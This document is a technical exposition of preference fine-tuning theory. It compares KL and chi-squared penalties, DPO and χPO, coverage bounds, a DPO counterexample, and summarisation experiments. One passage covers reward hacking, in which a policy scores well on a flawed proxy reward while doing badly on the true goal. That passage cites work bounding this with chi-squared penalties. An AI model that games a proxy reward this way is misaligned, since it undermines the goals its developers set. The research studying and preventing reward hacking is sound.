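Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. We can treat it as a single decision, so it avoids the difficulties that build up over many steps. The prompt x is the state, the whole response a is the action, and the language model is the policy π(a | x). As in a bandit, the Bellman error of a candidate function is its error in the reward.

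The log contains n prompts, each with two responses from a reference model π_ref and a label for the one that a person preferred. The reference model, usually the product of earlier training on example answers, acts as the behaviour policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* makes the common assumption that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a beats b with probability

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

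for an unknown reward r between 0 and R_max. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. The labels reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, which is enough for choosing among them.

The policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so the density ratio is

w(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x).

This ratio was unknown in the hospital examples, but an algorithm can compute it for language models because they assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes to each token can produce very large ratios. If fine-tuning makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. The computed ratio measures coverage only if the logged responses came from π_ref. If other models wrote them, the ratio compares π with the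 wrong distribution.

### What a small KL divergence can hide

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits a reward model r̂ to the labels and then maximises E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). The penalty discourages the policy from drifting to responses on which r̂ is unreliable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while the second moment averages the ratio itself:

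KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log w] ≤ log E_π[w] = log(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)).

A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but the converse fails. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference model gives with probability e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million, and scales down all other responses equally. Then

KL = 0.01 · log(0.01/e^(−20)) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.14,

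χ² ≈ 0.01²/e^(−20) + 0.99² − 1 ≈ 48,500.

The L2 norm of the ratio is about 220. No realistic log contains the response, so the reward model's estimate of its reward is an extrapolation.

If a policy gives this response a probability of only 1%, a wrong estimate of its reward lowers the policy's value by at most 1% of R_max. But under a KL penalty, the probability may rise much higher. Suppose the response has probability e^(−20) under π_ref, r̂ gives it a reward higher by 1 than all the others, and β = 0.04. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β), so the odds of the response are e^(25) · e^(−20) = e^5, and the policy chooses it 99.3% of the time. With a penalty of (β/2)·χ² instead, the optimal density ratio for the response is 1 + 1/β = 26, so its probability is about 5 in 100 million. In general, the largest ratio can grow like exp(R_max/β)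 under a KL penalty but only like 1 + R_max/β under a chi-squared penalty.

### The penalty as a lower bound

The chi-squared penalty has the right size to act as pessimism. Write C(π) = E_π[w] for the second moment, and let e be the root-mean-square error of r̂ over the reference model's responses, after shifting r̂ to have the right average for each prompt. By Cauchy–Schwarz, r̂ misjudges the expected reward of any policy π by at most e√C(π). Since

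e√C ≤ βC + e²/(4β),

subtracting βC(π) from the estimated reward gives a lower bound on J(π), up to the constant e²/(4β). If π̂ maximises the penalised estimate, then for every comparison policy π

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ e√C(π) + βC(π) + e²/(4β).

Like the other pessimistic guarantees, this bound does not depend on the learned policy's second moment. Setting β = e/(2√C(π)) makes it 2e√C(π). A KL penalty cannot replace βC(π) in this proof, because C(π) can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

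One well-covered comparison policy samples 16 responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest true reward. Without ties in reward, its second moment is 16²/31 ≈ 8.3.

### From DPO to χPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. For the best KL-penalised policy, r(x, a) equals β log w(x, a) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the labels. It maximises

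Σ log σ(βφ(w(x, a₊)) − βφ(w(x, a₋))), with φ(z) = log z,

where a₊ is the preferred response and a₋ the other one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* changes the function φ to

φ(z) = z + log z

and clips the difference inside σ to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max. The resulting algorithm is chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO. The new term z comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the policy no longer determines the rewards of those responses. Any positive weight up to 1 on the logarithm gives the same guarantee.

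Suppose β = 0.05 and one response has a ratio of 1. For the policy to represent another response as better by a reward of 1, that response needs a ratio of e^(20), or about 485 million, under DPO and about 18 under χPO.

The guarantee assumes that the policy class Π contains the best policy for the penalised objective, and that βφ(w) differs by at most V between any two responses to the same prompt. If β suits the comparison policy π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

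J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R_max) · √(C(π)·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The better response wins 99.3% of comparisons when the reward difference is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so it is hard to tell the two differences apart from labels. The right β depends on C(π), and the paper gives no way to choose β from the data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for all comparison policies at once, but the bound then contains C(π) instead of its square root. For the best-of-16 policy, this raises the factor from 2.9 to 8.3.

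The assumption about V limits every candidate's density ratio to roughly V/β, which amounts to all-policy coverage, but this limit alone does not explain the theorem's error of order n^(−1/2). An analysis that used only this limit would have an error of order √(1/(βn)) from overestimated policies and a further error of order β from the penalty. The best choice of β balances the two and gives an error of order n^(−1/3).

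### A case where DPO fails

The paper's counterexample has one prompt and four possible responses. With n = 1,000, the reference model gives a standard answer half the time, two rare answers, A and B, 0.05% of the time each, and a useless answer the rest of the time. The standard answer has reward ½, A has reward 1, and B and the useless answer have reward 0. The analyst considers only the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of A and B.

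With a probability of about 13.5%, none of the 2,000 logged responses is A or B. The two reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and the algorithm may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.05, the two methods turn the same mistake into very different policies:

| | Standard answer | Answer B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02 |
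| χPO | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

No algorithm could have learned from the log that A was good. But the log covers the standard answer well, and χPO performs almost as well as a policy that always gives it. DPO makes every response in the log less likely, including the best one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* links this to reports that DPO training can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

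A larger β helps DPO here, reducing its loss relative to the standard answer to 0.03 at β = 0.145. The full lower bound therefore adds a second prompt, where the standard answer is better than the alternatives by log 2/(2 log n), or 0.05 here. A β large enough to prevent the mistake on the first prompt keeps the policy too close to the reference model on the second. If ties are broken unfavorably, the loss for every β is at least of order 1/log n with constant probability, and halving an error of that order requires squaring the number of pairs.

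The same lower bound applies to DPO with an added supervised term that rewards keeping the reference model's responses likely. Earlier guarantees for that method assumed a convex class of reward functions, an assumption that does not hold for neural networks.

### Summaries and other tests

The experiments in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* fine-tuned Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against those in the dataset. The table shows how often each method's summaries won, with standard errors over three random seeds:

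| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The methods perform about equally well at their best settings, but χPO tolerates long training and a small β much better. Comparing them at the same β favours χPO, however, because the same β gives it a stronger penalty.

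Five of the six χPO settings in the table also replace the chi-squared penalty with a weaker one. Large ratios made training unstable, so the researchers used a small search to choose between keeping the term z in φ and replacing it with z^(1/4). With the replacement, a ratio of 10,000 contributes 10 instead of 10,000. According to the paper, similar guarantees hold for such penalties, but with slower rates. Only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes uses the full chi-squared term, and χPO won that comparison by about 6 percentage points.

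Independent support comes from work on reward hacking, where a policy scores well on a flawed measure of success (a proxy) and badly on the real goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ over the states and actions of a base policy. Scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ², and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

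true gain ≥ ρ · (proxy gain) − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²).

With ρ = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward is certain to improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.75 standard deviations. More data would not remove the subtracted term, because the proxy itself is wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. They trained with online reinforcement learning, not from a fixed dataset. The chi-squared penalty tended to be less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL penalty and often led to a higher true reward. In tasks with several steps, they penalised the divergence between visitation distributions. The ratio of these distributions can no longer be computed directly, so they estimated the divergence with a neural network.

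### Fast rates when the penalty is part of the goal

Other theoretical results are more favourable to KL, partly because they measure error differently. The guarantee for χPO measures error on the original reward and uses the penalty only in training. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, measure error on the regularised objective, which is the expected reward minus the penalty, so they compare the learned policy with the one that maximises this objective. They also assume that the log contains noisy rewards, though they extend the results to preferences.

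Reaching an error of ε on the original reward generally takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. On the regularised objective, order 1/ε can be enough, because the objective curves downwards around its maximum, so a small deviation from the best policy causes a loss proportional to the square of the deviation.

A chi-squared penalty makes this easy to see. With the penalty (β/2)·χ², the best density ratio is

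w = 1 + (r − r̄)/β,

where r̄ is the reference model's average reward for the prompt, as long as this expression is never negative. An error in r̂ changes the ratio by that error divided by β, after shifting r̂ to have the right average. The regularised loss is therefore

(β/2) · E_{π_ref}[(r̂ − r)²/β²] = e²/(2β).

This is a fast rate because e² shrinks like 1/n, and the bound has no coverage coefficient. Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for all penalties whose defining function f is strongly convex. The learner needs no separate pessimism, and they give a matching lower bound.

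Coverage returns when we go back to the original reward. A comparison policy π pays a penalty of (β/2)·χ²(π‖π_ref) that does not count against its original reward, so

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ e²/(2β) + (β/2)·χ²(π‖π_ref).

With the best β, the right-hand side is e·√χ²(π‖π_ref), which shrinks like 1/√n. This is essentially the χPO guarantee again. The fast and slow rates describe the same policy by two measures, with β fixed for the fast rate and shrinking as data accumulate for the slow one.

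For the usual KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues show that coverage matters even on the regularised objective. In the worst case, any algorithm needs a sample size of order

C* · log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²),

where C* is the largest density ratio of the best penalised policy and log N measures the size of the reward class. The fast rate applies only when ε is below β. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 still falls under the slow rate.

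Their algorithm, KL-PCB, nearly matches this bound, but it does not rely on the KL penalty for pessimism. It first subtracts a margin from each estimated reward, so that r̂ is at most r with high probability, and then maximises the KL-penalised objective. Its guarantee replaces C* with a coefficient that depends on the reward class. For linear features this is E_{π*}[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ], where Σ is the second-moment matrix of the logged features and π* is the best penalised policy. The margin also protects the original reward. If r̂ never exceeds r, then for every comparison policy π

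J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[r − r̂] + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Neither term contains the learned policy's density ratio. The DPO counterexample therefore shows only that KL is too weak as the sole protection, and algorithms that combine a KL penalty with other protection may still work. In practice, valid margins are hard to compute for a large neural network. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-N sampling by subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each response's score before choosing the highest.

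In the four-response example, how much of the failure is avoidable depends on the objective used to measure it. Under the regularised objective with β = 0.05, the best KL-penalised policy gives answer A 95.7% of the time, a density ratio of about 1,900. No algorithm can reliably find that policy from a log that lacks A, so part of the failure on this measure is unavoidable because the target policy has poor coverage. χPO avoids the failure when performance is measured against the standard answer on the original reward.

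In simulations, Zhao and colleagues found that error fell roughly as 1/n on two-armed bandits under both penalties. On linear bandits, worse coverage raised the error under KL but made little difference under chi-squared once the sample was large. On a task built from images of handwritten digits, the gap under KL shrank as the amount of data grew. They scored each method on its own regularised objective, so the results do not show which penalty gives responses with higher reward.

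### Reversing the KL divergence

Some fine-tuning methods use the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. It mainly penalises a policy for sharply lowering the probability of responses that the reference model gives. When the policy moves 1% of its probability to the response with reference probability e^(−20), the forward divergence is only 0.010. It would still be 0.010 if the reference model never gave that response, but the usual KL and chi-squared divergences would be infinite.

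Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first fast rates for this penalty, again with error measured on the regularised objective. The best penalised policy has the form

π(a | x) = β·π_ref(a | x) / (λ_x − r(x, a)),

where λ_x exceeds every reward for the prompt and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The forward-KL function f(z) = −log z is not strongly convex, so the 2025 result for strongly convex penalties does not cover it. As in KL-PCB, the algorithm subtracts margins from the rewards, and only the best penalised policy needs coverage. For S prompts and A responses, a sample size of order (C*)²·S·A/(βε) is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound is of order S·A/(βε), so the rate in ε is right, but the best dependence on C* is unknown.

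The fast rate again disappears when the penalty is weak. With two responses, the error is at least of order min(1/(βn), 1/√n). The theory also assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability. If some responses have zero probability and β is below 1, the log may not determine the best policy, because the forward penalty does not rule out responses that the log cannot contain. Restricting the policy to responses with positive probability under the reference model fixes this.

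| Result | Objective for measuring error | Source of pessimism | Coverage in the guarantee | Sample size for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Original reward | The penalty | Second moment for any comparison policy | 1/ε² |
| KL-PCB | Reward minus KL | Margins on the reward | Class-dependent, for the best penalised policy | 1/(βε) |
| Strongly convex penalties, including chi-squared | Reward minus the penalty | None needed | None | 1/(βε) |
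| Forward KL | Reward minus forward KL | Margins on the reward | Largest ratio of the best penalised policy | 1/(βε) |

The appropriate objective depends on why the penalty is used. If it only guards against errors in r̂, the original reward is the right measure. If staying close to the reference model is valuable in itself, for instance to keep responses varied, the regularised objective is reasonable. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) observes that work on fixed datasets often uses the original reward, and compares that work with online results for the regularised objective. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) prefers a third measure, the distance from the learned policy to the target policy, because a high average reward can hide a collapse in the model's behaviour.

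### Preferences that no reward can explain

The Bradley–Terry model rules out cyclic preferences, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To allow for cycles, one can look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that single-policy coverage is not enough for this goal. It gives two problems in which the log covers an ideal policy with a density ratio of at most 2. Every algorithm still has an expected error of at least ⅛ on one of them, however large the log is. The learner also needs comparisons between a response and its strongest opponents to know that the response holds up against all others.

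An iterative version of χPO works under a stronger condition. For every policy the learner might choose, some well-covered opponent must be nearly as strong against it as the strongest opponent. The logged data still doesn't have to cover every policy.

### Preference fine-tuning in 2026

Recent comparisons of fine-tuning methods have not settled whether the chi-squared penalty helps larger models. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares ten methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, but does not include χPO. After a correction for response length, DPO won 48.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and SimPO, which uses no reference model, won 51.9%. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) also omits χPO from its tests on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, although several of the methods it tests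 address sensitivity to settings such as β, where χPO did best on Pythia.

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces χPO's logarithmic loss with a squared loss on the preference probabilities, to handle corrupted labels and protect the labelers' privacy.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes offline preference optimisation as mostly reweighting behaviour that the model can already produce, as one would expect when the density ratio is limited. Iterative DPO, which generates new responses during training, usually does better than DPO on a fixed dataset, but the improved coverage from these responses may not be the main reason. Controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) trace much of the advantage to the separate preference model that iterative methods use to label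 the new responses. An offline method that trains such a model and then distils it into the policy performed about as well as iterative DPO, with about 42% less training time.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also analyses χ²-RLHF, which combines a separate reward model with the chi-squared penalty. The method replaces the ratio π/π_ref in the penalty with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η. Without this cap, a few sampled prompts with very large ratios could dominate the estimated penalty. With η of order β/R_max, the guarantee still depends on the comparison policy's second moment but no longer on V. The labelled pairs determine the reward model's error, while the policy can train on additional unlabelled prompts, which are much cheaper to collect.
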